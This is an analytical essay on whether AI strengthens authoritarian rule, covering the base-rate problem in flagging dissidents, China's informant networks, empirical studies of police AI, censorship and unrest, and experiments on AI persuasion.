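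Accounts that OpenAI has banned give some idea of what surveillance tools Chinese officials might want. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user with likely government links who asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs. In OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026), users whose vocabulary resembled that of China's public security system wanted software that would collect posts by "key persons", analyse their videos and send out risk notifications. ChatGPT gave them general advice about storing and managing data. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had used the travel system, and its evidence covers only people who try its own products.

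Laws may also become broader if machines can help to enforce them. China's Ethnic Unity Law, which took effect in 2026, forbids parents from instilling ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. In *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, Lopez and Ottinger (2026) argue that only AI could realistically supply the labour to enforce such a broad law. But language models can misread a joke or leave out an important sentence when they summarise text, and an officer who reads only the summary is unlikely to notice.

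### Searching for 1,000 people among 10 million

To score people, a developer usually trains a model on many past cases to find the characteristics that went with a particular outcome. Shanghai's "206 System", which helps prosecutors and judges decide whether to detain a suspect, uses historical case data. Two academics with inside access found that it used more than 50 variables, including a suspect's occupation, assets and credit history. Such a model partly learns whom the authorities chose to pursue in the past, which may be quite different from who was dangerous.

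According to a study quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), repression can also make the data less useful, because frightened people hide their opinions. The study calls this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" and found that censorship models in China became less accurate where there had been more repression. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) adds that posts from foreign platforms only partly fill the gap, because Chinese users have their own coded language.

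Even with good data, someone has to choose a *decision threshold*, the risk score above which the system flags a person. A harmless person above the threshold is a *false positive*, and an opponent below it is a *false negative*. Suppose that 1,000 protest organisers live among 10 million people. The table compares a loose and a strict threshold with a system like the one in Avinash's story, assuming that "99.9% accuracy" means it correctly classifies 99.9 percent of organisers and 99.9 percent of everyone else.

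| System | Organisers flagged | Organisers missed | Harmless people flagged | Organisers as a share of everyone flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose threshold: catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 900 | 100 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| Strict threshold: catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 700 | 300 | 9,999 | 6.5% |
| Avinash's system: right about 99.9% of each group | 999 | 1 | 9,999 | 9.1% |

Most of the people flagged in every row are harmless because harmless people far outnumber organisers. If b is the share of organisers in the population, s the share of organisers the system catches and f the share of harmless people it wrongly flags, then organisers make up bs / (bs + (1 − b)f) of everyone flagged. Here b is only 0.0001, so even a tiny f outweighs a large s. For half of the flagged people to be organisers, a system that catches 90 percent of organisers could wrongly flag only about one harmless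 person in 11,000.

If the officer knew nothing else about a flagged person, the chance that the person was an organiser would therefore be only about one in eleven. His claim of 99.9% accuracy might not even show that the system works, because a program that flagged nobody would classify 99.99% of this population correctly.

If unrest spread and 100,000 of the 10 million people were protesting, the loose threshold would catch 90,000 of them and wrongly flag 99,000 others. Nearly half of the flags would be correct, but the police would have far too many people to arrest one by one.

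### Review and punishment

The loose threshold produces 100,890 flags. If an officer spends two hours reviewing each one, a single scan of the population would occupy about 112 officers for a year. That is manageable, since Pei puts China's uniformed police at about 2 million, or roughly 14,000 for every 10 million people. But a system that looks for protests has to run more than once a year. If it ran every week and wrongly flagged different people each time, the reviews would occupy about 5,800 officers, some 40 percent of the force. The police might then skip the reviews, or do them so quickly that they achieve little.

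Reviewers also have reasons to accept the system's assessments. An officer who clears a man who later leads a protest may lose his career, but he may face no consequences for detaining a harmless man. In Xinjiang, early versions of the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, software for monitoring and arresting Uyghurs, wrongly classified some people as high risk. Ryan and colleagues recount that police had orders to follow the platform without question. Courts are unlikely to catch such mistakes later. Chinese courts acquitted 418 people in 2024 and convicted 99.7 percent of defendants, and prosecutors who use the 206 System do not tell the defence how its model works or how accurate it is.

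The choice of punishment affects how much the errors matter. Arrests use up cells and officers and can anger whole families, but a state can also deal with people with less effort, by blocking a train ticket or sending someone to knock on the door. *The Sentinel State*, Publishers Weekly's review of Pei's book, mentions such door knocks as a form of intimidation. AI does little to reduce the work of an arrest, but it can make a travel ban almost effortless, because once the records are linked an official only has to change a database entry.

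Monitoring does not always make repression more selective. Ryan and colleagues describe AI in Xinjiang and Tibet as an extension of policies that amount to collective punishment. A government that regards a whole ethnic group as suspect has little need to identify the organisers within it, and can use the same software to watch or detain far more people.

### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call the choice of a threshold "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". A lower threshold leaves fewer opponents free to organise but sweeps in more harmless people, who may turn against the government. They think better technology cannot remove this dilemma, partly because dissent is rare. People also change their behaviour once they learn what attracts attention, so a model trained on last year's protesters relies on habits that this year's protesters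 have dropped. Officials distort the data as well. They may hide incidents when their superiors want calm, and inflate threats when their superiors want vigilance.

In China, they argue, the result is "threshold whiplash". Local officials tighten controls at sensitive moments because Beijing judges them on stability. If the public reacts angrily, Beijing loosens the controls and tries to repair the damage with propaganda.

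The main example is China's Health Code, which gave people a green, yellow or red status during the pandemic and could stop those with the wrong colour from travelling or leaving home. It sent people into quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable appeal. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of bank depositors red to keep them from travelling to a protest. Resentment at the controls grew, and the White Paper protests broke out in November. Beijing announced a sweeping relaxation on 7 December, but it also punished some of the protesters.

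The episode supports only part of the argument. The Health Code was designed to detect infection, so its false positives are weak evidence of how well AI can identify dissidents. The officials in Henan used the system to stop people they had already chosen, so the problem there was not a badly set threshold. Economic strain also pushed Beijing to relax the rules, so it is hard to tell how much the wrongly quarantined contributed. Still, the protests are good evidence that people will blame the government when a system confines them for no reason they can see.

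Anastasopoulos and Lian also go too far when they write that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events, because the size of the problem depends on error rates, which could fall. Every imperfect system has to trade missed organisers against false flags, but a better system has fewer of both. Suppose there were 1,000 organisers in a population of 10 million. If reading private messages let a system catch 90 percent of them and wrongly flag only one harmless person in 100,000, it would produce 900 correct flags and about 100 false ones. No published evidence shows that any system comes close to this, and people who have not yet decided to organise would not have written messages about it.

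Their distinction between two uses of AI is more persuasive. They accept that AI can reliably confirm the identity of someone the police already suspect, but doubt that it can pick out unknown opponents among millions of ordinary people. In 2019 the Moscow metro's cameras helped police identify Nikolay Glukhin after he had demonstrated alone, and Hangzhou's system found a man who was already on a list. Neither case required predicting what a stranger would do.

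### How a government could live with the errors

Some governments may tolerate false positives. Moving from the strict threshold in the table to the loose one catches 200 more organisers and flags 89,991 more harmless people, or about 450 for each extra organiser. A ruler who cared only about staying in power would accept this if missing one organiser threatened their rule more than 450 times as much as wrongly flagging one harmless person. That might not be the case if every flag led to an arrest, but it could easily be if a flag led only to a warning message, or if most of the wrongly flagged people belonged to a minority that the majority would not defend.

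A government can also run another cheap check on the people it has flagged. Suppose a second test flags 90 percent of the organisers on the list from the loose threshold and 1 percent of the harmless people. The list shrinks from 100,890 people to about 1,810, of whom 810 are organisers. A third test of the same quality leaves 729 organisers and about 10 harmless people. Repeated checks could therefore solve much of the rare-target problem, though this government would miss 271 organisers instead of 100.

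That calculation holds only if the tests' errors are independent. A language model that rereads the same messages is likely to misinterpret the same joke. A visit from a neighbour who knows the suspect would be a much better second test, but it takes a person's time, and the neighbour may hold a grudge.

Surveillance may also intimidate people even when it is inaccurate. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether the guard is watching. People who believe that the state sees everything may censor themselves even if the cameras are broken. This *chilling effect*, in which people avoid lawful speech or action because they think someone is watching, costs the government very little.

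Surveillance can also deter people when most of those it flags are innocent. With the loose threshold, 99 percent of flags are wrong, but an organiser has a 90 percent chance of being flagged and a harmless person has a 1 percent chance, so staying out of politics is still much safer. The deterrent weakens only when the two risks are close, because obedience then offers little protection.

Anastasopoulos and Lian expect the bluff to fail once people see the system make mistakes, and PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* suggests that tools of control may create the discontent they are meant to suppress. Iran is a test of both ideas. The government installed cameras to detect women who broke the dress code, but many women kept defying it, and millions of people joined protests in January 2026. Surveillance did not prevent the uprising, but the government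 survived it by using live ammunition and foreign militias. Anastasopoulos and Lian say the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

### The people behind China's cameras

Pei thinks accounts of China's surveillance overstate the role of technology. In *The Sentinel State* (2024), he argues that the system depends mainly on labour and organisation. He estimates from local government yearbooks that between 9.8 million and 15.4 million people, or 0.7 to 1.1 percent of the population, serve as ordinary informants, mostly without pay. The police recruit additional, more specialised informants.

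The Communist Party spreads surveillance work among security agencies, universities, neighbourhood committees and state-owned companies, and party committees at every level of government coordinate it. This lets China keep its secret police fairly small. Pei calculates that if China had as many secret police per head as East Germany did, it would have about 8.5 million, more than four times the size of its entire uniformed police force.

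Much of the effort goes into watching people the authorities have already identified. Pei estimates that two large watch lists contain between 7.3 million and 12.7 million people, including repeat petitioners, former soldiers and members of ethnic minorities. Local officials and informants have to check on many of them in person to confirm where they are. Around politically sensitive dates, a team of five may watch a single important target.

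Informants make up for several weaknesses of the technology. They can hear what people say after leaving their phones at home, and provide the independent second check that makes a flag useful. Pei's book appeared before local police forces announced their DeepSeek projects, so AI may since have taken over some of the clerical work. Even online, though, AI has not made people unnecessary. CyberScoop, reporting on an OpenAI study from February 2026, describes operations against critics of the Chinese government that used hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts alongside local AI models. Pei also cautions that outsiders know little about how the high-tech part works, because most research relies on records of what the police bought.

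Pei's figures suggest how many false flags China could handle. A system that wrongly flagged 1 percent of 1.4 billion people would produce 14 million names, more than the watch lists contain now. Pei thinks the present system could be overwhelmed if another 1 percent of the population began protesting or engaging in other anti-government activity, and a similar number of false flags might strain it about as much. A false-positive rate of 0.1 percent would add 1.4 million names, which the existing network could probably handle. A government that bought Chinese cameras and software but lacked a comparable network would have far fewer people to check its flags. Pei expects such governments to monitor their citizens more closely than before, but not to match China's degree of control, because they cannot import an organization like the Communist Party.

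## What studies of real surveillance find

Police buy surveillance technology where they expect trouble, so places with more protests have more cameras, and a simple comparison could wrongly suggest that cameras cause protests. The better studies avoid this mistake by using changes in surveillance or unrest that had unrelated causes, such as a rollout schedule, an administrative border or the weather. Most test the second link of the scenario, the claim that cheap monitoring weakens opposition.

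### Unrest and facial recognition in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined several sets of data on China, including 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that uses software to extract events from news reports. They also searched nearly 3 million government contracts for purchases from facial-recognition companies and found 28,023 by public security agencies. A municipal police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system in 2018 that had to cover at least 30 million people.

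They first asked whether police buy this technology in response to unrest. They compared prefectures, administrative areas that usually contain a city and the counties around it, from one quarter to the next. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies), or about 18 reported events, contracts for facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations, or about 0.7 contracts, in the following quarter. The average prefecture had 2.4 events and 1.7 contracts a quarter, so an increase of 18 events is unusually large. Purchases increased only slightly before the unrest and much more just after it, which suggests that the police were reacting to it.

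An economic shock could still have caused both the unrest and the purchases. The researchers therefore used the weather, which can keep crowds at home regardless of police plans. A statistical procedure selected the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures and their combinations, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. When the researchers used only the unrest that these conditions predicted, the estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because the procedure splits the data at random and the median estimate over 100 splits was 0.24, much closer to the simple comparison.

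It is harder to tell whether the purchases work, again because police buy more where unrest is likely. Beraja and colleagues therefore asked whether weather that usually brings people onto the streets does so less in places with more police AI. Leaving out the terms that account for fixed differences between places and periods, their equation is:

unrest = β₁ × AI + β₂ × weather + β₃ × (AI × weather)

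Here "AI" is the stock of police AI contracts a prefecture had accumulated by the previous quarter, and "weather" is the amount of unrest that the weather predicts. If the technology suppresses unrest, β₃ should be negative. The estimates are about 0.92 for β₂ and −0.23 for β₃, so increasing the AI stock by one standard deviation reduces the effect of the weather by 25%. Where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by at least half.

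Two null results make this finding more convincing. Cameras alone had no detectable effect, as one would expect if nobody has time to watch the footage. AI bought by public hospitals, schools and banks also had no detectable effect, so the finding probably does not just reflect competent local governments that like new technology.

There is reasonable evidence that police AI dampens flare-ups, but the study does not show how much it reduces unrest overall. The estimate of β₁ is −0.008, which means that in average weather a prefecture with more police AI had almost the same amount of unrest as one with less. Prefectures with more AI and cameras together had more unrest in average weather, perhaps because their police had expected trouble and prepared for it. In the simplest version of the analysis, β₃ narrowly misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, though it passes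 once the researchers control for population.

Censorship could also distort the results, because a prefecture where the police control the news may look calmer than it is. But the researchers found similar results for protests, public demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently, and their counts were close to Radio Free Asia's. The main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which make up almost 40 percent of police AI contracts in Xinjiang, so the study is less informative about the region where surveillance is most intense.

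The study also contains a little evidence on the automation link. A year after a police department bought AI, it was hiring fewer people, and more of its recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. The software seems to have replaced some patrol work while creating a need for people to analyse its output, and the departments were still far from being able to do without officers.

### What the suppliers gain, and what they export

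The first two links of the scenario could strengthen each other if repression also improves the technology. Beraja and colleagues tested this by following companies after their first police contract in a prefecture where unrest had been above the median in the previous quarter. Within two years, these companies had produced about 10 more software products, a 48.6 percent increase. Some of the new software was for commercial customers, and the companies became three times as likely to start exporting.

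The researchers call these contracts politically motivated, but they infer the motive from the timing. They found that police contracts led to more new software than contracts from other government departments in the same places, which makes it less likely that good connections with local officials explain the result. But the number of new products is a poor measure of their quality, and the researchers describe most of them as small inventions. They also caution that China's political stability does not yet depend mainly on AI, and that its AI industry does not depend mainly on repression.

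The export result is based on only 176 deals among 7,837 facial-recognition companies. To find them, the researchers started from a bibliography that the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, had compiled on government purchases of AI surveillance in 75 countries. It includes a Huawei "safe city" project in Laos, a German company's sale to China and an Israeli company's sale to Brazil. Governments can therefore buy this equipment from companies in democracies as well as from China.

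Sales records do not show what happened after delivery. Testing whether imported surveillance reduces unrest would require comparing buyers with similar places that did not buy, which the study does not attempt. Pei also argues that most governments lack the organisation that makes China's system effective, which is good reason to expect weaker results abroad. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) summarises a related point about China from the sociologist Han Zhang, who calls his framework a "two-layer panopticon". Information does not stop a protest until local police or neighbourhood workers act on it, and governments have historically had little ability to check whether these people were patrolling and reporting. A government that imports cameras to watch the public may still not know whether its own police are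 doing their jobs.

### More arrests and slower growth in benefits

A ruler can prevent protests by giving people benefits or by arresting those who might organise. Xu (2020) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that the choice depends on how much the ruler knows. In his theory, a ruler faces a few radical opponents and many moderate ones, and a protest succeeds only if both groups join. Radicals are expensive to win over and may take the money and protest anyway. Moderates cost less to win over, but people hide their views out of fear, so the ruler cannot tell the two groups apart.

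A ruler in this position does best to provide benefits that everyone receives, such as public healthcare. These satisfy the moderates, so they don't join the radicals. If surveillance makes the police likely enough to find the radicals, arresting them costs less than providing these benefits and leaves the moderates without organisers. The theory predicts that better surveillance leads to more targeted repression and less generous public benefits. It applies to stable dictatorships without large resource revenues, because a ruler with enough oil money may be able to afford both.

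This is close to what Acemoglu and Robinson's model implies when the cost of repression falls. But Xu's rulers cut some spending on the public, whereas the rulers in Acemoglu and Robinson's model decide whether to share power. Xu's evidence bears only on concessions made through spending.

Xu tested the theory on China's Golden Shield Project, a police system that links population databases with records from hotels, internet cafés and ticket offices. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a journey to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the trip. About 40 prefectures had completed the first phase by 2005, and the other 280 or so finished later. Xu compared changes in county spending between the two groups. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that spending would have changed by the same amount in both groups if neither had finished early.

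After 2005, security spending was 11.6 percent higher in the early group than this comparison would predict. With a second method, which accounts for each county's spending in the previous year, the estimated effect is 3.6 percent. Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower limits of the effect. The budgets exclude most of the cost of the Golden Shield itself, which the central government paid.

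Relative to the other counties, a county in the early group spent about 29 million yuan more a year on security, 31 million less on welfare and 10 million less on agriculture. Xu found no detectable effect on education spending. The welfare and agriculture figures reflect slower growth rather than an absolute cut, so they do not necessarily mean that anyone lost a benefit.

Xu argues that the counties had not simply spent the money on police, because the shortfall in public spending was about 60 percent larger than the increase in security spending. That figure appears to include the fall in education spending, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Without it, the shortfall is still about 40 percent larger, so his argument holds.

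The bigger difficulty is that Xu identifies the early prefectures from a list of those that won awards in 2006 for excellent work on the project. A well-connected, capable police force might win an award and also obtain a larger budget, whether or not its new databases made any difference. The spending data also end in 2007, only two years after the first phase. The two groups had followed similar paths before then, which supports the comparison but does not rule out the effect of another change at the same time.

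Xu's second test avoids some of these problems. From 2006, the authorities introduced street cameras in three waves, eventually covering 660 pilot counties and districts. Xu counted political prisoners using a database that a US congressional commission compiles from human rights groups' reports. It contained 4,531 usable cases from 2006 to 2017, an average of 0.13 per county per year. He estimated that a pilot county detained between 0.08 and about 0.1 more people a year than other counties. When he left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where arrests are especially common, the lower estimate fell to 0.04 and the upper one stayed at about 0.1.

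By 2017 the difference between pilot and other counties had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents or that people may have learned to hide from the cameras, but the data cannot show which happened. The control could last if the police had run out of people to arrest, but it had already begun to fail if dissidents had learned to hide.

The cameras had less consistent effects on public benefits. Pilot counties had 2.4 percent fewer hospital beds and produced 4.7 percent less grain than expected, but their welfare centres and school enrolments did not change detectably. Xu argues that greater efficiency cannot explain the smaller harvest, because cameras in cities could not have made agricultural spending more efficient. But it is also hard to see how street cameras would reduce a county's harvest. Rapid urban growth in the pilot counties might explain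 the shortfall, although Xu controls for population and industrial output.

Xu's findings are compatible with the fall in police hiring that Beraja and colleagues report, because the two measure different things. His figures for security spending cover courts and prosecutors as well as police, and they end years before facial recognition became common. A government could easily spend more on security while recruiting fewer patrol officers.

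When many people depend on the state for work, a government can selectively punish its opponents without advanced technology or prison. In 2004, Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela obtained the names of several million voters who had tried to remove him from office, and officials received the list in a simple program called Maisanta. Xu cites research by Hsieh and colleagues, which found that people identified as opponents afterwards earned 5 percent less and were 1.3 percentage points less likely to have a job. Venezuela still held elections, so the case is relevant to elected leaders who want to dismantle limits on their power.

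### Internet access and killing in Syria

A government that fears an uprising can shut down the internet to make it harder for opponents to organise, or leave it on and monitor what they say. Gohdes (2020), in *Repression Technology*, studied how the Syrian government's control of internet access related to violence during the civil war. She argues that leaving the internet on lets the security forces intercept messages and learn whom to target, especially in areas they do not fully control. A shutdown cuts off that information as well as the opposition's communications.

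Her findings fit this argument. Where people had more internet access, a larger share of the government's killings targeted particular individuals, and where access was limited, violence was more indiscriminate. This is some of the most direct evidence that digital information can make repression more selective. It also means that a government loses some of its ability to monitor people when it cuts off their internet access.

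The Syrian government decided where people had internet access, which makes cause and effect difficult to separate. It might have cut a town's connection because it planned to bombard the town, so the shutdown and the indiscriminate killing may have been parts of the same decision. The study measures access, not how much the government intercepted. Its results also come from a regime that was fighting for territory, while Xu writes about rulers who want to stop an opposition from forming.

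Gohdes (2023), in *Repression in the Digital Age*, adds evidence from Iran and a global comparison of internet outages and state repression. She concludes that digital infrastructure supports security forces when they use violence. The global comparison makes it less likely that the pattern is unique to Syria. But it has the same difficulty, because governments usually cut the internet when they already face a threat.

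### Fear, habit and mistrust

Data on arrests and killings don't capture people who stay quiet because they fear surveillance. The best-known attempt to measure this chilling effect comes from a democracy. In *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney examined traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects. Traffic fell after June 2013, when the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American online surveillance, even though the readers had done nothing illegal and the government had not threatened them.

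The study suggests that publicity about surveillance can change lawful behaviour, but page views are an indirect measure of fear. They do not show who stopped reading or whether those people found the information elsewhere, and public interest in terrorism changes for many other reasons. Reading less about terrorism is also very different from staying away from a protest, and the study cannot show how large the effect would be under a government that arrests its critics.

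The fear that surveillance creates may also fade. Chen and Zhan (2025) argue in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* that surveillance in China makes people follow everyday rules partly because they regulate themselves and watch one another. They expect this effect to weaken as people get used to the cameras and learn what they can get away with. That would be a problem for any ruler who used the cameras to intimidate people rather than find them, but less of one if the police punished enough people to keep the threat believable.

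People can only fear surveillance that they know about. Guo and Kostka, in *Knowing Is Disturbing*, point out that authoritarian governments conceal much of their digital control and use propaganda to make it seem normal. Xu suggests that they keep it secret because people who see what the government can monitor hide their opinions better, and the dictator again struggles to learn what they think. He expects rulers to publicise a few arrests as a warning and keep the rest quiet. Publicity therefore helps a government deter people but makes it harder to gather information about them.

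The longest record of how surveillance affects a society comes from East Germany. Each regional Stasi office chose its own approach within its territory, so neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a regional border could have very different numbers of informers even if they were otherwise similar. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) compared such counties to estimate how the informers affected people after German reunification in 1990.

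People from counties with more Stasi informers had less trust in one another and in institutions. They also had lower incomes, more unemployment and less self-employment. According to *Stasi Spying Victims Have Social and Economic Disadvantages*, a summary from the German economic research institute ZEW, people from the most heavily monitored counties earned 84 euros a month less than people from counties where the Stasi was less active.

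Mistrust could help a ruler, since people who suspect their neighbours are less likely to organise with them. In that respect the study supports the second link of the scenario. But the lower incomes suggest that mass informing also damages the economy that funds the police. The study compares places with more and fewer informers in a country whose regime collapsed everywhere at once, so it offers no evidence that informers made the regime last longer.

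AI surveillance may not cause the same economic damage. Stasi informers were colleagues and friends, so people who learned about them had good reason to trust others less. Cameras don't give people that reason. Xu thinks this is partly why modern dictatorships prefer digital surveillance to networks of informers, although by Pei's figures China still has millions of informers. If Xu is right, AI would remove some of the economic damage that limited older police states. But it might also do less to stop people from trusting one another and organising, because part of the Stasi's power came from the suspicion it created.

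### From fewer protests to a secure regime

None of these studies shows that surveillance keeps a regime in power. The Chinese studies compare places governed by the same party throughout the period, so they cannot test the last step of the scenario, in which surveillance helps a regime survive. Their estimates of local effects are more believable because the counties share a constitution, a leadership and an official ideology.

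Most local protests would not have threatened the government anyway. Many are about wages, land or pollution, and the protesters may have no wish to bring down the Communist Party. Leaders also face threats from insiders, and data on facial-recognition contracts and the number of political prisoners do not show whether surveillance protects against those threats. Xu suggests, as a hypothesis for future research, that it might, because a ruler who prevents protests relies less on the army and is therefore less exposed to a military takeover.

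Comparing countries can give a misleading estimate of surveillance's effect because capable governments buy more technology. Suppose there are 50 strong regimes and 50 weak ones, and surveillance has no effect on how long any of them lasts. Over ten years, 90 percent of the strong regimes and 60 percent of the weak ones survive. If 40 of the strong regimes and 10 of the weak ones buy surveillance systems, 84 percent of the buyers will survive, compared with 66 percent of the others. A researcher who could not measure the strength of each regime might wrongly attribute this 18-point difference to surveillance.

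The bias can also run the other way. Beraja and colleagues found that local police buy more after unrest, and if national governments do the same, the buyers will include many regimes that are already in trouble. A technology that helps regimes survive could then look useless or even harmful to them. A simple correlation between digital repression and regime survival is therefore weak evidence in either direction, unless the researcher can use a factor, such as the Chinese rollout schedule, that affected purchases without affecting the regime's prospects.

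Local estimates of what police AI does may not reflect its national effect. They would overstate the national benefit to the government if police AI in one prefecture pushed organisers into the next, and understate it if surveillance everywhere left organisers with nowhere safe to meet. The White Paper protests of 2022 took place in several Chinese cities despite years of investment in these systems.

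The data in both Chinese studies end before those protests. *AI-tocracy*'s data stop in 2020 and Xu's prisoner records stop in 2017, so neither study covers police use of large language models. The technology they studied could recognise faces, track identity cards and search for keywords. The existing estimates are therefore better evidence about identifying people the police already want than about discovering opponents nobody has noticed.

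## Controlling what citizens and rulers know

An elite can protect itself by removing content that helps people act together, by persuading people that it governs well, and by shaping what AI assistants tell people about politics. If an organiser's messages reach nobody, or reach only people who think the country is well run, the government doesn't need to arrest the organiser. But rulers also learn about their country from what people say and post, so a government that distorts this information may mislead itself.

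### Rulers who rely on their reputation

In *Informational Autocrats*, Guriev and Treisman (2019) argue that dictatorships based on mass repression have largely given way to a subtler kind, whose rulers try to convince the public that they are competent. Using several sources, including a new dataset on methods of control, Guriev and Treisman found that recent autocracies had become less violent and tried harder to hide the repression they still used.

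*A theory of informational autocracy* (Guriev and Treisman, 2020) presents a formal model in which citizens cannot directly observe whether their leader is competent. They judge from their living standards, state propaganda, and what well-informed people such as journalists say in independent media. If they conclude that he is incompetent, they overthrow him. The leader can spend tax money on propaganda, censorship, buying off the well-informed or equipping the police, but the taxes lower the living standards by which citizens judge him.

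Guriev and Treisman's *How Modern Dictators Survive* uses an earlier version of the model to show that an incompetent ruler can survive under these conditions only if economic shocks are not too large. His reputation may even improve while living standards fall. In the model, censoring well-informed critics and buying them off are substitutes, since a ruler has little reason to pay people he has already silenced, but both make propaganda more effective. When the ruler uses censorship, hard times lead him to spend relatively more on censorship and propaganda.

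A calculation with invented numbers, much simpler than their model, shows why a ruler would want to hide the censorship as well. Suppose people initially think their leader is equally likely to be competent or incompetent. A bad year happens 20 percent of the time under a competent leader and 60 percent of the time under an incompetent one. A free press would expose an incompetent leader 90 percent of the time and would never falsely accuse a competent one. After a bad year with no exposé, people who believe the press is free put the chance that their leader is competent at 77 percent, because they take the silence as good news. People who know that censorship lets the press expose only 10 percent of incompetent leaders put that chance at 27 percent. But after three bad years, even those who believe the press is free drop to 27 percent, if they treat the continuing silence as a single piece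 of evidence.

AI could help such a ruler by making propaganda and censorship cheaper, which would leave more money for living standards. But it could also hurt him if chatbots gave everyone the knowledge that only journalists and academics used to have, because he would then have far more people to silence or buy off. The theory is also relevant to elected leaders, because this kind of autocracy is hard to distinguish from a weak democracy. It is less useful for explaining a government like Iran's, which survived the protests of January 2026 by shooting people.

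### What Chinese censors remove

In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) report that Chinese social media censors were trying to stop collective action. They built a system that downloaded millions of posts from nearly 1,400 social media services before the censors could remove them, and then checked which ones disappeared. Even vitriolic criticism of the state and its leaders was no more likely to disappear than other posts.

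Lantern, which makes software for getting round internet censorship, reports the paper's finding that censorship rose by an average of 27 percentage points when online discussion surged around an event that might lead to collective action. It did not rise during surges about government policy or other news. During the surges linked to collective action, censors removed about 80 percent of posts, whether they criticised the state or supported it, compared with about 10 percent on other topics. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media* gives the example of the artist Ai Weiwei, whose arrest in April 2011 led to a burst of posts and a sharp increase in censorship.

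This policy makes sense for a ruler who wants to know what is going wrong. Beijing can learn about a corrupt mayor from a complaint, which does little harm if the people who agree with it never meet. A crowd is dangerous even when it supports the government, because its members learn that they can organise and may later do so for other causes.

Other researchers disagree about the motive. *Dilemma of Criticism* cites an argument that the Communist Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. The two explanations are hard to separate in a case like Ai's, because the arrest of a famous artist could both embarrass the party and prompt protests. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, re-examined the finding in light of the party's practice of inviting public comments on policy. Criticism that officials invite is a poor test of how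 much they will tolerate. The posts also date from before Xi Jinping became leader, so the censors may have become stricter since.

AI has made the question harder to study. The Carnegie Endowment reports that WeChat, Weibo and Douyin now use AI systems that scan text, photos and videos in real time and can block a post before anyone sees it. King and colleagues could measure censorship only because there was a delay between posting and deletion. The Chinese regulator is also pushing companies to improve their tools. Pan and Xu quote its report on an enforcement campaign between April and July 2025, which names two companies, 360 and DeepInsight Technology, that had improved their language software to block politically sensitive and pornographic content more accurately.

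### How persuasive AI is

Rulers who censor information still have to persuade people who can see for themselves that prices are rising. The best evidence on whether AI could help them comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments in Britain with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them, and then rated the policy again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

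| Human persuaders | Increase in agreement over the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They picked the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Forty-three of them tried again after practising against the AI that had beaten them, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

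AI seems to have won by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants mostly could not tell them apart, so a government with a weak case could use inaccurate claims to persuade people.

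In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence over the control group, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers. So AI can change what people do as well as their stated opinions, at least when very little money is at stake.

Most of the effect on attitudes had worn off when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the conversation.

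### From a paid conversation to mass politics

The participants had joined a paid study, and their policy conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Few citizens would give a government chatbot that much attention. If 5 percent of a population held one such conversation and each person moved by 12.9 points, average opinion would shift by about 0.6 points, and only 0.1 points would remain several months later. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave that to future research.

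Participants also heard only one side. In a competitive election, both parties could use persuasive AI, and some of the effects would probably cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the AI might then gain the most influence, because they could decide which positions their models could be used to promote. Cheap AI persuasion might also help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents.

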